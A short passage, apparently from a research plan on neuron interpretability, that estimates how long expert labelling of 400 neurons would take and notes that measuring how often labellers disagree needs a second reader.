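Either kind of sample seems feasible. The expert who labelled neurons for Choi and colleagues spent about 3.6 minutes on each, so 400 would take 24 hours at that rate. Reading the whole activation range and deciding which meanings are related would take longer, and measuring how often people disagree would require a second reader.
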